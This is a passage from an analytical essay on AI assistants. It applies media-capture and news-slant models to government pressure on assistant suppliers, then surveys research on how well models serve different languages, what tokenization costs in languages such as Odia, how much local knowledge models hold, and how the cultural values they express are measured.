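The number of papers needed to make silence too expensive depends heavily on τ. It is nine if favours cost the politician only what they are worth to the owner, and three if they cost three times as much. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned outlets without real editorial independence, and low for owners with other businesses that the government can help. They expect foreign owners to be less beholden to the government. On that reasoning, the Kenyan government would find an American assistant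 harder to capture than a Kenyan one, though Washington might find it easier. Local ownership would therefore not necessarily bring independence.

Lower entry costs also help. If the chance of a story is 80% and a newspaper costs £2 million to set up, the market supports only four independent papers, which is too few to resist capture. At £1 million it supports nine. An open base model would make it much cheaper to start an assistant, which is probably the best support for LeCun's project in the capture model.

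In another version of the model, papers choose how much to spend on investigation, and only the better ones find the harder stories. The politician in the example can afford to buy off five papers. A scandal therefore comes out only if the sixth-best paper can find it, because the five better papers can find it too and the politician can't pay all six. If the sixth-best paper has no reporters, adding more papers ranked below it doesn't help. Similarly, a dozen weak local assistants might add little protection to a market with two good ones.

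Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where newspaper ownership was concentrated and 5.3 years where it wasn't, and corruption was worse in the first group. They call this evidence crude and rightly don't claim that it shows causation, since a long-serving government has also had more time to put newspapers in its allies' hands.

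### When readers want the slant

In the capture model, readers want the truth and somebody pays to hide it. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) asked what competition does when readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

Their example is a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%, which two newspapers report differently without printing anything false. One has the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the number of people out of work, quotes a gloomy economist and prints a photograph of a queue for benefits. The other has the headline "Turnaround in Sight", says that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points and quotes an optimist from Goldman Sachs.

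In the model, the facts are a number *d*, and a reader's belief about them is a number *b*. Readers dislike heavy slanting, but they also dislike news that is far from *b*. If the two dislikes are equally strong, a newspaper that wants to please a reader reports the midpoint between *b* and *d*. If all readers share the same belief, two rival newspapers print the same slant as a single newspaper would, and competition only lowers their price.

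Where readers' beliefs differ, competition makes the slant worse. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1 and the facts are at 0.4. A single newspaper that serves everybody aims at the average belief, 0, and reports 0.2. Two rivals aim at −1.5 and +1.5, beyond their most extreme readers, and report −0.55 and 0.95. They move this far apart to avoid a price war, since the less alike the papers are, the fewer readers either can win by cutting its price.

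The conscientious reader, Mullainathan and Shleifer's term for someone who reads both newspapers, does benefit. Each newspaper slants its coverage by leaving out inconvenient facts, so she finds in one what the other omitted, and in the simplest version of the model she recovers the whole truth. But the newspapers must slant in opposite directions, because two that slant toward the same prejudice leave out the same facts.

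Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does, and they expect the least accuracy on subjects where a whole country agrees, such as the character of a foreign nation. This is a serious problem for a proposal that assistants should reflect local values. If people in one country share a dislike of their neighbours, ten assistants made there for them might all confirm it, and a foreign assistant might be the only one to mention the facts on the other side.

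Many people use assistants free of charge, which weakens the motive to go to extremes, but companies still have a motive to please users, and an assistant can tailor its answers to each one. Mullainathan and Shleifer didn't consider a supplier who could do this, but their formula suggests that, with the facts still at 0.4, a user at +1 would hear 0.7 and a user at −1 would hear −0.3. Those answers are milder than the rival newspapers' reports, but both could come from the same company. To cross-check an answer, a user would have to pretend to hold different views.

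The two models give different results for competition because they describe different dangers. More outlets make it harder to hide a provable fact from everybody, but they don't make the average person's view of the world more balanced. Besley and Prat accept that competition can increase bias when the bias comes from readers' wishes. They also report that, in an earlier version of their model, outlets with strong ideologies could cost a government more to silence. A partisan press may therefore be good at preventing a cover-up even if it informs its readers badly.

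### Where assistants differ from newspapers

In the capture model, a paper can profit from refusing a bribe because readers switch to it when it alone has the story. Someone who asks one assistant all her questions has no reason to switch over a scandal she has never heard of. Besley and Prat say that an outlet must earn less from a story when more of its rivals also have it, though their exact revenue formula isn't essential. That condition fails if nobody ever switches.

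In the earlier example, if there are three equally popular assistants and users don't switch between them, each gives up only its own third of the £12 million by staying silent. The government would pay £18 million in total to silence all three, and the same total if there were thirty.

| Independent suppliers | Cost of silence if users move to whoever has the story | Cost if users never switch |
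|---|---|---|
| 3 | £54 million | £18 million |
| 6 | £108 million | £18 million |
| 30 | £540 million | £18 million |

The government may not need every assistant to withhold the story. If users who hear it don't pass it on, the government can leave the smaller assistants alone and still keep most voters from learning of it. Real users fall between the two columns, since some consult several assistants and many hear news from friends.

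A story may also be worth less to an assistant's supplier than to a newspaper. A scoop sells newspapers, but only a small share of conversations with assistants are political, and few people choose an assistant for its coverage of scandals. If the story were worth £2 million instead of £12 million, it would take 34 suppliers to make silencing them too expensive, even if users switched freely.

Newspapers are also public, so an editor can read a rival's front page, correct its errors and follow up its stories. An assistant answers in private and, as the audit of political identities showed, may treat users differently according to their politics. Dragomir (2026) observes in *Who Owns the Answer* that researchers designed their tools for measuring pluralism around the owner, the outlet, the audience and the editorial line, not around automated answers.

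Outsiders can at least question an assistant whenever they like. A newspaper that drops a story leaves no trace, whereas anyone who knows what to ask can find out whether an assistant will discuss it. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* is testing ten AI systems in ten countries, in English and in local languages, to see which news sources they show, cite, distort or leave out. Such tests can expose a general pattern, but they can't establish what an assistant told a particular voter the night before an election.

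An honest outlet's power to check a government depends heavily on whether its story spreads, as it did in Peru. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori, kept careful records of his bribes, and according to Besley and Prat the media received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians. He didn't bother to bribe Channel N, a small cable station. In September 2000 it repeatedly broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman. The larger channels then showed it too, and the government collapsed within months. A single honest outlet was enough because it broadcast to everyone at once and its rivals could not ignore it. If the only honest source had been an assistant that described the video to users who asked, far fewer Peruvians would have learned of it, and they would not have known how many others had.

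Assistants differ from newspapers in that they have no reporters. An assistant that searches the web could have passed on Channel N's story, but journalists still have to supply most of the proof that the capture model concerns. One independent newspaper could inform the users of thirty assistants if the assistants retrieved its articles. If a government silenced the newspapers, though, even honest assistants would have no such articles to retrieve.

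Finally, thirty assistants may be less independent than thirty outlets, because several can share a base model. Suppose twelve companies run assistants that all use one of two base models. If a government wants them to hide a new scandal, it has to persuade all twelve companies, since each writes its own instructions and chooses its own sources. At the earlier price of £18 million each, that costs £216 million, more than re-election is worth. But if the government wants to keep an old massacre out of the next generation of base models, it can approach the two developers. Even if each demanded £18 million, the total would be only £36 million.

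Whether the number of assistants or the number of base models matters depends on where someone can make the change. Open weights help because a developer that gives in to pressure can't alter the copies that operators have already downloaded. An operator that knows about a gap in the model can also fill it by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to an archive. But an operator that chose a ready-made model because it lacked the resources to examine one may not know about the gap.

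### Letting users choose the bias

In *Steering Responsible AI*, the data-governance researcher Stefaan Verhulst (2023) made a case much like LeCun's, which he called algorithmic pluralism. He too rejects the belief that designers can build an unbiased system, which the critic Nora Khan calls the "fallacy of neutrality". Most critics ask companies to be more open about bias, but Verhulst also wants people to be able to choose among algorithms that reflect different values, and so in effect choose the biases they live with.

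Verhulst takes his examples from social media. Users of the network Bluesky can switch between feeds, including some built by outside developers, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. He sees choice as a middle way between leaving the platforms alone and letting governments regulate what people read, which could turn into censorship. He also hopes it will help people step outside their echo chambers.

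Verhulst lists the main risks himself. Users may not want a choice, may not understand the options, or may pick whatever repeats their existing opinions. Platforms that offer a menu may feel less responsible for what is on it. If a law requires such menus, the largest companies will find it easiest to comply.

The second of those sentences is the best reply to him, and Mullainathan and Shleifer explain why the worry goes beyond laziness. If people like to have their beliefs confirmed, a better choice of biases lets them find one that fits those beliefs more closely. Verhulst could answer that a bias someone has chosen is easier to recognise than one that a company imposed without saying so. That seems right, and it may make a user more careful, but it doesn't give her the facts that her chosen assistant leaves out.

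Bluesky is also an easier case than AI assistants. Its feeds rearrange posts that other people wrote and anyone can look up, so a user can see what a different feed would have shown her, whereas an assistant writes the text itself. Baker's concern about ownership would also apply, because if one company runs all the assistants on offer, users get variety but the company's power isn't reduced.

### Law without an editor to regulate

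Verhulst and LeCun both think the tradition of media pluralism can guide AI policy. The legal scholars Gilad Abiri and Emanuel Towfigh argue in *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) that the tradition's legal tools don't carry over to AI. Their title refers to a condition in which one culture's way of knowing becomes the default and every other becomes a deviation from it.

They attribute this to the base model, which takes on the assumptions of the few languages and cultures that dominate the internet. They argue that after training, nobody can trace an assumption to its source and remove it, and that fine-tuning and instructions change the model's output but not its knowledge. A religious school can choose the books in its library, but if it adopts an AI-assisted curriculum, it also takes in the assumptions of the model behind it.

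The law has protected variety of opinion in two ways, and they find both inadequate. Free speech rights protect a dissenter's ability to speak but do nothing about a system that has already absorbed her writing and given it almost no weight. Media regulation, such as the old American rule that broadcasters must present contrasting views, governs the choices of identifiable editors. Generative AI, they write, "has no editorial gate to regulate and no discrete decision to review." They want the law to govern training itself: the data, alignment methods and model design.

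The claim about editors is too strong. Elon Musk's public correction of Grok was an editorial decision by an identifiable person. Operators make similar decisions whenever they write instructions, rank sources or tell people how to rate answers, and a regulator could demand records of all of these. Abiri and Towfigh's argument is stronger for assumptions that nobody chose, such as the pizza and Christmas that GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers.

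Media law also limits ownership. A rule against one company owning two television stations applies whatever the stations broadcast, so no one has to review editorial decisions. A government could apply the same kind of rule to assistants. *Epistemic Subordination* discusses rules about content and says little about ownership.

Speech rights could protect people who build a different assistant as well as people who write. Abiri and Towfigh answer that training a base model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes more text than most minorities have. This is a strong objection to building a model from scratch but a weaker one to adapting an existing model, as some of the remedies they cite do. For example, Shangbin Feng and colleagues leave a base model unchanged and connect it to smaller models, each trained on the knowledge and norms of one community. If such methods work well, the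 default isn't as irreversible as the essay claims, and a community can change it without waiting for a law about training.

Abiri and Towfigh's argument still shows a gap in the comparison with the press. Two newspapers with different owners usually have different reporters, who notice different things, while two assistants with different owners may have learned from nearly the same text. Splitting up ownership would stop one company from deciding what everyone hears, which Baker would count as a success, but it wouldn't add knowledge that was missing from the text both companies used.

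## How well assistants serve the world's languages

Companies offer their assistants in a hundred languages or more, but "speaking" a language can mean four separate things. In Marathi, for example, an assistant may write fluently, reason as well as it does in English, know local facts such as the rules for a tenant in Pune, or cost no more to use than in English. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A developer can make Marathi conversations cheaper without collecting any new facts about Maharashtra.

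### Fluency and reasoning

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that a model can write a Finnish paragraph that reads like a native speaker's and still accept a sentence with a suffix that any Finnish child would correct. The researchers, who work for the language-services company RWS, had linguists in 30 languages write sentences testing points of grammar that English lacks, and kept the ones that existing models misjudged. Of 53 models, 29 did no better than chance at telling the correct sentences from the faulty ones, and the best two got about 68% right. The same models did much better on ordinary errors, so the result matters more for checking a contract than for chatting.

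Burkert and colleagues also had each model translate English sentences into another language and back, and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning survived. German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. A language's score closely followed its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages whose text is 41% English and about 0.0001% Fijian. Maltese was an exception, scoring 0.74 with one of the smallest shares. It has a large supply of professionally translated documents because it is an official language of the European Union, so a public institution can apparently make up for a language's small web presence.

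The gap in translation quality between the best- and least-resourced languages is narrowing. Between the oldest and newest models in the test, released from 2024 to mid-2026, the average score for the ten least-resourced languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The average for the best-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because there was little room for improvement.

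Assistants are closer to equal performance across languages in reasoning than in translation. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on the same 500 exam questions in ten languages. The models averaged 89.2% in English, 84.9% in Hindi and 84.4% in Korean, the lowest average of any language tested. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes the gap between languages as nearly closed on two popular tests of mathematics and general knowledge, where recent models can usually do in the other tested languages what they can do in English.

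Their method measures this carry-over separately from general improvement. They asked each model every question ten times in each language, then estimated how often a model that always answers correctly in the original language also does so in another. For facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, the estimate was about 82% for both a small and a large open-weight model from OpenAI. The large model answered more of the translated questions correctly, 25% compared with 18%, only because it had learned more of the facts to begin with.

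Open-weight models lag further behind proprietary ones in poorly covered languages, which complicates LeCun's plan to build local assistants on an open base. *HealMed* (2026) compared accuracy on medical questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu with accuracy in six better-covered languages. Accuracy was between 1.9 and 5.5 percentage points lower for the five proprietary models, and 21.7 points lower for the best of the other models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), which used a test where guessing earns 50%, Google's open Gemma models scored over 98% in the best-resourced languages, but no model family passed 69% in the least-resourced ones. A start-up in Senegal that wanted to give medical advice in Wolof might therefore do better, for now, by renting a closed model.

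### What the same message costs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are produced by a program called a tokenizer. The developer fixes the tokenizer's vocabulary before training the model. In the usual method, a computer starts with single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a large body of text, makes that pair a new unit, and repeats the process many thousands of times. If English dominates the text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", then "the", and most common English words end up as one token. Odia, the main language of the Indian state of Odisha, appears so rarely that few of its letter sequences merge, and its words stay in fragments.

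Developers who build on a company's model pay per token, so text that splits into more tokens costs more. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. With the tokenizer that OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, an average sentence takes 26 tokens in English and 131 in Odia. They then priced an imaginary customer-support service with 100,000 chats a month, each of which would use 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. At the November 2026 prices of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the bill would be as follows.

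| | English | Odia |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens a month | 80 million | 401 million |
| Cost of input, at $0.25 per million | $20 | $100 |
| Output tokens a month | 40 million | 200 million |
| Cost of output, at $2 per million | $80 | $401 |
| Total | $100 | $501 |

The Odia service costs five times as much for the same conversations. It is also slower, because the model produces its answer one token at a time, and it can consider only a fifth as much text at once, because the model's limit is measured in tokens. People who use a free assistant don't pay the extra cost, but they still wait longer, and the assistant loses track of a long conversation sooner.

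Hindi needs 1.57 times as many tokens as English on this tokenizer, Marathi 1.82 times, and Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script, 13.7 times. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a median of 1.88 times for African languages on the same tokenizer, with 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. An unusual script raises the token count but isn't the only cause. Mizo, from north-east India, uses Latin letters and still needs about 1.8 times as many tokens.

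The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of language. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that the same Odia service would cost about $54 a month on the model from Sarvam, an Indian company, and the English one $38. They work for a Mumbai company that has its own tokenizer, which gives them a commercial interest in the problem, but they published their counts for others to check. Their figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

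### What the models know about a place

Most multilingual tests of AI models began as American or other English-language exams, so passing one in Bengali requires no knowledge of Bangladesh. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. It separates questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics, from questions whose answer depends on the country, such as the speed limit. It also separates well-documented facts about a place, such as a major historical event, from knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and local cooking.

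Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest overall, at 79.7%. It answered 86.4% of the well-documented questions correctly, but 75.2% of those that depend on local sources. The average drop between the two kinds of question was 14.5 points across the four frontier models. Gemma 4, the best open-weight model, scored 12.4 points below Gemini overall.

Some facts seem to be missing from all the models. Romanou and colleagues tested models on questions about particular places, in both the original language and English. On 13.6% of these questions, the models taken together did no better than guessing in either language. The share was more than 30% in a few countries, and among countries with many questions it was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. English is the official language of both, so knowledge about a country may be missing from the training text even when its official language is well covered.

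All four frontier models scored higher in the original language than in English translation, by 3 to 9 points overall, whereas nearly all the open-weight models did better in English. Better access to local knowledge through the local language can't fully explain the frontier models' results, because three of the four also scored higher in the original language on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as algebra problems. Gemini's gap on those questions was almost 6 points. Some of the English versions may be worse questions, since GPT-5.5 made the translations and nobody checked all of them.

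Translation may also explain why tests disagree about which language assistants work better in. Models score higher in English on exams written in English and translated into Hindi or Korean, but frontier models score higher in the local language on exams originally written in it.

### Why asking in English often still wins

A Greek who asks about Greek inheritance law might get a better answer in English because the model understands English better, or in Greek because it learned the law from Greek text. Raw scores combine the two effects. Zhang, Fei and colleagues tried to measure them separately in *The Masked Advantage* (2026), using about 80 models and 13 languages other than English.

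They asked each model two sets of questions, in English and in the local language. One set needed no knowledge of any particular culture. The other came from regional exams, and native speakers confirmed that it needed local knowledge. From the answers they calculated three numbers:

- The *global gap* is the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English on the culture-neutral questions. It measures general command of the language.
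- The *local gap* is the same difference on the cultural questions, where command of the language and access to local knowledge both count.
- The *knowledge gap* is the local gap minus the global gap. It is an estimate of how much the local language helps a model reach local knowledge.

The cultural questions might simply be harder, so subtracting percentages wouldn't be fair. Zhang and colleagues instead used a model from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

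log(chance of right ÷ chance of wrong) = ability − difficulty.

If a question is equally hard in both languages, its difficulty cancels when one ability is subtracted from the other, so the gap is the difference in the log-odds of a correct answer. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly in English would have a 73% chance in the local language if the gap were +1, and a 27% chance if it were −1.

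The global gap favoured English for every model and language shown in the main results, averaging −0.79, while the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of cases. Telugu and Nepali, the least-resourced languages in the study, had an average global gap of −1.22 and an average knowledge gap of +0.95, which leaves a local gap of −0.27. At that gap, a model with a 50% chance of correctly answering a question about Nepal in English has about a 43% chance in Nepali. Asking in Nepali helps the model recall the fact, but not enough to make up for its weaker Nepali. The local gap was positive on average for Chinese and French, and positive in most languages for the closed frontier models. These models have the smallest handicap outside English, so the benefit of using the local language usually outweighs it.

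The design can inflate the knowledge gap because the culture-neutral questions were originally written in English and the cultural ones in the local language. If translation makes a question even slightly harder, it lowers local-language scores on the neutral questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both errors increase the gap. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

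The local gap also depended on where a model's developer was based. The table gives the gap for models from a region and for all other models. The last column converts each gap into the chance of a right answer in the local language when the chance in English is 50%.

| Language | Models from the region | Other models | Home advantage | Chance in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +1.07 | +0.28 | +0.79 | 74% against 57% |
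| Arabic (UAE models) | +0.82 | −0.12 | +0.94 | 69% against 47% |
| French | +0.70 | +0.38 | +0.32 | 67% against 59% |

The objection about translation applies less to the home advantage, because all the models answered the same translations. But the home advantage rests on only six models from China, three from France and two from the United Arab Emirates. It also compares each model with itself, so a Chinese model could have a high figure because it is poor in English, and +0.79 doesn't mean that it answers questions about China better than GPT-5.4 does. The figures support only the claim that developers in these three places have built models that lose less, or gain more, when people ask about local matters in the local language. Two models built for Europe as a whole had a home advantage of only 0.18, and none in the knowledge gap.

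Adapting an existing model brought some of the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested five models that developers had trained further on Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered cultural questions better in their target language than in English. But the knowledge gap rose above the general models' average only for Greek and Polish. For Persian and Arabic, the extra training seems to have improved the models' command of the language without adding much local knowledge.

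### Noticing a local custom

Exam questions test whether an assistant can answer a direct question about a fact, but someone visiting a home or planning a funeral needs it to point out problems unprompted. Choi and colleagues wrote 100 everyday requests for each of ten countries, each with a breach of local custom or law hidden in it. In one, a user in Türkiye asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many Turks consider disrespectful. Ten frontier models identified the problem 83% of the time when asked about the custom directly, but 50% of the time when it was one detail in a longer request. For these longer requests, the rate was 70% for the United States and 38% for India.

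For seven of the countries, the researchers also tried the requests in English. On average, the models detected 47.48% of the breaches in the local language and 47.54% in English, but the results differed by region. Detection rates were 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan.

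Choi and colleagues suggest that travel writers and academics have explained non-European customs at length in English, so an assistant can draw on those explanations more easily when asked in English. They call this only suggestive, and seven countries are too few to settle it. The explanation is plausible for etiquette, which foreigners write about because they get it wrong. If it is right, a Korean who asks in English gets help from descriptions of Korea written for outsiders, which is a little uncomfortable.

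### Who switches to English and who stays away

Judging from records of use, people seem to respond to these gaps. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024. English was strongly over-represented in Asia and Africa compared with the languages people speak there, and languages that models handled badly were especially rare. Poor quality is one likely reason. Schoolwork may be another, because many pupils in Africa and South Asia have to write their assignments in English anyway. It was the most common use in most countries, and especially common in poor ones.

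Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) surveyed 81 frequent AI users. Of those whose main language wasn't English, 89.5% said they switched away from it when using AI, mostly to English and mainly because they expected better answers. That is about 60 people, most of them fluent in English. Cohere, which sells language models and promotes their multilingual abilities, recruited the respondents through social media and research groups, and half of them worked in technology or engineering. One respondent wrote that they never got an answer when they asked in Kajkavian Croatian whether the number eleven tram was running, while an assistant understood every nickname for a Toronto subway line.

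People who speak no English can't switch to it when an assistant works poorly in their own language, and may not use an assistant at all. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's usage data to compare countries by their dominant language. In 2025, about 10% of working-age people used AI in countries whose dominant language has little text online, compared with 21% in other countries. Most of the difference reflects wealth and infrastructure. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the paper estimates that language lowers the share of users by 2.1 percentage points. About 12% of working-age people in those countries would therefore use AI if their language were better covered.

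That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points. Countries with poorly covered languages may also differ from others in ways the adjustment missed. The classification is crude too, because it counts Chad, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo as having a high-resource language, presumably French, although many people there speak other languages at home. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the language effect between 2024 and 2025.

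### Whether the large companies will close the gap

Poor service in a language is an argument for more suppliers only where the existing ones won't improve it. A Zulu speaker who gets worse medical advice than an English speaker has good reason to want a better assistant, but Google could meet that need by improving its assistant's Zulu.

AI companies are improving their service in many languages. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's tokenizer with GPT-4o's, Marathi went from needing 5.0 times as many tokens as English to 1.8 times, and Odia from 12.5 to 5.0. The large closed models also have the smallest performance losses on medical questions. Companies compete on language service as well. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's, and that Google's tokenizer uses far fewer tokens than most for the most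 expensive languages.

Santali, by contrast, got slightly worse under the same change of tokenizer, going from 12.8 to 13.7 times as many tokens as English, while Sarvam's latest models need only 1.8 times as many. Here a local supplier cut the cost of serving a language when the largest company had not. The reason is probably commercial, since each Santali conversation uses more computing than an English one and few Santali speakers are likely to buy a subscription. Cohere adds that people who get poor answers leave, so the company has less data from them to improve with. Facts about Ghana that no model can provide are also unlikely to turn up in a larger crawl of the same web pages, so somebody has to collect them.

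A government or university could help without building an assistant, by publishing Santali text and Ghanaian reference works for every developer to use, much as European institutions in effect did for Maltese. OpenAI's assistant would then serve Santali speakers and Ghanaians better, and would probably attract more of them as a result.

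## Whose values an assistant expresses, and how that is measured

An assistant can write flawless Korean, know Korean inheritance law and still give advice that few Koreans would give. Suppose Ji-woo, an office worker in Seoul, asks whether to move her widowed father into a care home because he has started leaving the gas on. The answer depends on costs and waiting lists, but also on what a daughter owes her father and how far she may put her own life first.

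LeCun wants assistants to reflect local values, which could mean three things in Ji-woo's case. The assistant might *know* the local norm and be able to estimate how many South Koreans disapprove of a daughter who puts her father in a home. It might *state* local values by answering a researcher's questionnaire as South Koreans usually do. Or it might *act* on local values by weighing the father's wishes, the family's expectations and Ji-woo's health in its advice roughly as people around her would.

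An assistant can describe a culture's values accurately, express them as its own or take them into account when giving advice, and doing one doesn't guarantee that it does the others. Similarly, a Danish anthropologist could describe Korean expectations about parents precisely, reject them on a questionnaire and still take them into account when a Korean friend asked her for advice.

### From knowing a norm to using it

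*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four leading models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ, and for many scenarios their estimates only weakly tracked which societies were more accepting. They did better on kissing and flirting, and their errors were somewhat smaller for more developed societies. Asking in the local language improved the estimates modestly. An assistant with this weakness might assure Ji-woo that her relatives will understand, because it predicts that people in Seoul would judge her much as people in Stockholm would.

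Even when a model knows a norm, its advice may not reflect it. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Kharchenko and colleagues in which models recognised that countries have different values but often failed to adjust their advice. Users may also never mention their nationality or their place in the family. *CCBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle this, using health questions that only hint at the norms of six cultures, including Afghan, Nepali and Vietnamese.

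The values a model expresses also depend on its role. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices. In some, the model judged another person's conduct, while in others it gave advice, chose on somebody's behalf or acted as an agent. On average, the models picked the more secular or freedom-minded option 80% of the time when judging somebody else, 67% when advising and 57% when acting as an agent. An assistant that approves of another family breaking with custom by using a care home might therefore be more conventional when it has to make the arrangements itself. However, each role had its own scenarios, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap.

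### Questionnaires for people, given to models

Most studies of models' values use questions from research on people. The World Values Survey has compared values and beliefs across countries since 1981. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2021 and had 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026). One question directly relevant to Ji-woo's problem is whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

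The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced much of the variation in values between countries to two scales. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, deference to authority and close ties between parents and children, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation in public life. A country's position on each scale comes from its average answers to a few questions, such as how important God is or whether most people can be trusted. The two positions are its coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel map, where Sweden is near the secular, self-expressive corner.

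A researcher can give a model the same questions and plot its answers on the map. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) does this with ten questions to check its own models, which are fine-tuned for particular regions. If a model lands near Sweden, its answers resemble the Swedish average. The map gives each country a single point, so it can't show how far Swedes disagree with one another.

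The other common scheme comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared countries on what are now six dimensions. These include power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power, and individualism, which would favour Ji-woo's own plans over her duties to the family. No formula converts a position on Inglehart and Welzel's map into Hofstede scores, so studies that use different schemes can't be combined into one ranking of models.

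Instead of using a questionnaire, researchers can also label the values that appear in an assistant's answers in real conversations. This comes closer to what users experience, but people who write in different languages also ask about different things, so researchers have to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the request.

### What wording and order do to the answers

Wording affects a model's survey answers much more than a person's. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that small changes in phrasing or format can materially change a model's answers. In an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, included in a review by Didenko and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the option in a particular position up to 92% of the time. Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't eliminate this bias.

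Psychologists often include opposite statements in a questionnaire, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties", to catch people who agree with everything. In a study by Meyer and colleagues, described in the same review, scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 in human samples, but 0.61 to 0.81 across 56 language models. Models that agreed more with one set of statements also tended to agree more with the opposite set. Habits of this kind accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. A model might therefore score high on "family duty" just because it agrees with most statements.

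Models' rankings are more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues varied the topic, the model's role, the language (English or Russian) and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Average scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale between some roles and topics, but the rankings stayed more similar than chance would explain. They were most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second for secular and freedom-minded choices in every role, while T-lite, a small Russian model, moved from 19th place to 4th on one of the two scales.

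But the researchers didn't vary the wording of the instructions, and they kept the two options in a fixed order. The secular or freedom-minded option came second in 91.5% of the scenarios that they could classify automatically, so a model that tends to choose the second option would look more liberal than it is. Their results give some reason to trust a large difference between two models on the same test, but little reason to believe that a particular model is "60% secular".

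A reliable questionnaire score could still be a poor predictor of the values in a model's advice. In STONIC, another test that Didenko and colleagues discuss, the correlation between models' questionnaire answers and the values expressed in their free-text responses to situations was only 0.04.

### Models from the United States and China

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid artificial questions by using 281 statements from Kialo, a website where people debate politics and ethics. They tested two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. Each model set out the arguments on both sides of a statement and then agreed or disagreed with it, in English and in Chinese.

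To turn the answers into Hofstede scores, the researchers had the same four models rate what agreeing with each statement implied, on a scale from −2 to +2. For example, agreeing that "Unpaid internships should be banned" counts as low tolerance of unequal power. The American models tended to agree with that statement and the Chinese ones to disagree. Across all six dimensions, differences between the two groups of models followed those surveys have found between American and Chinese people. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed.

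That comparison exaggerates the contrast because it includes only the statements on which the two groups disagreed. The table gives the average scores for all relevant statements, with the American models answering in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese.

| Dimension | What a high score means | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Accepting unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
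| Individualism | Putting personal goals before the group | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement | Valuing success, wealth and distinct gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Avoiding risk | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | Giving up present rewards for later ones | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | Enjoying life freely | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

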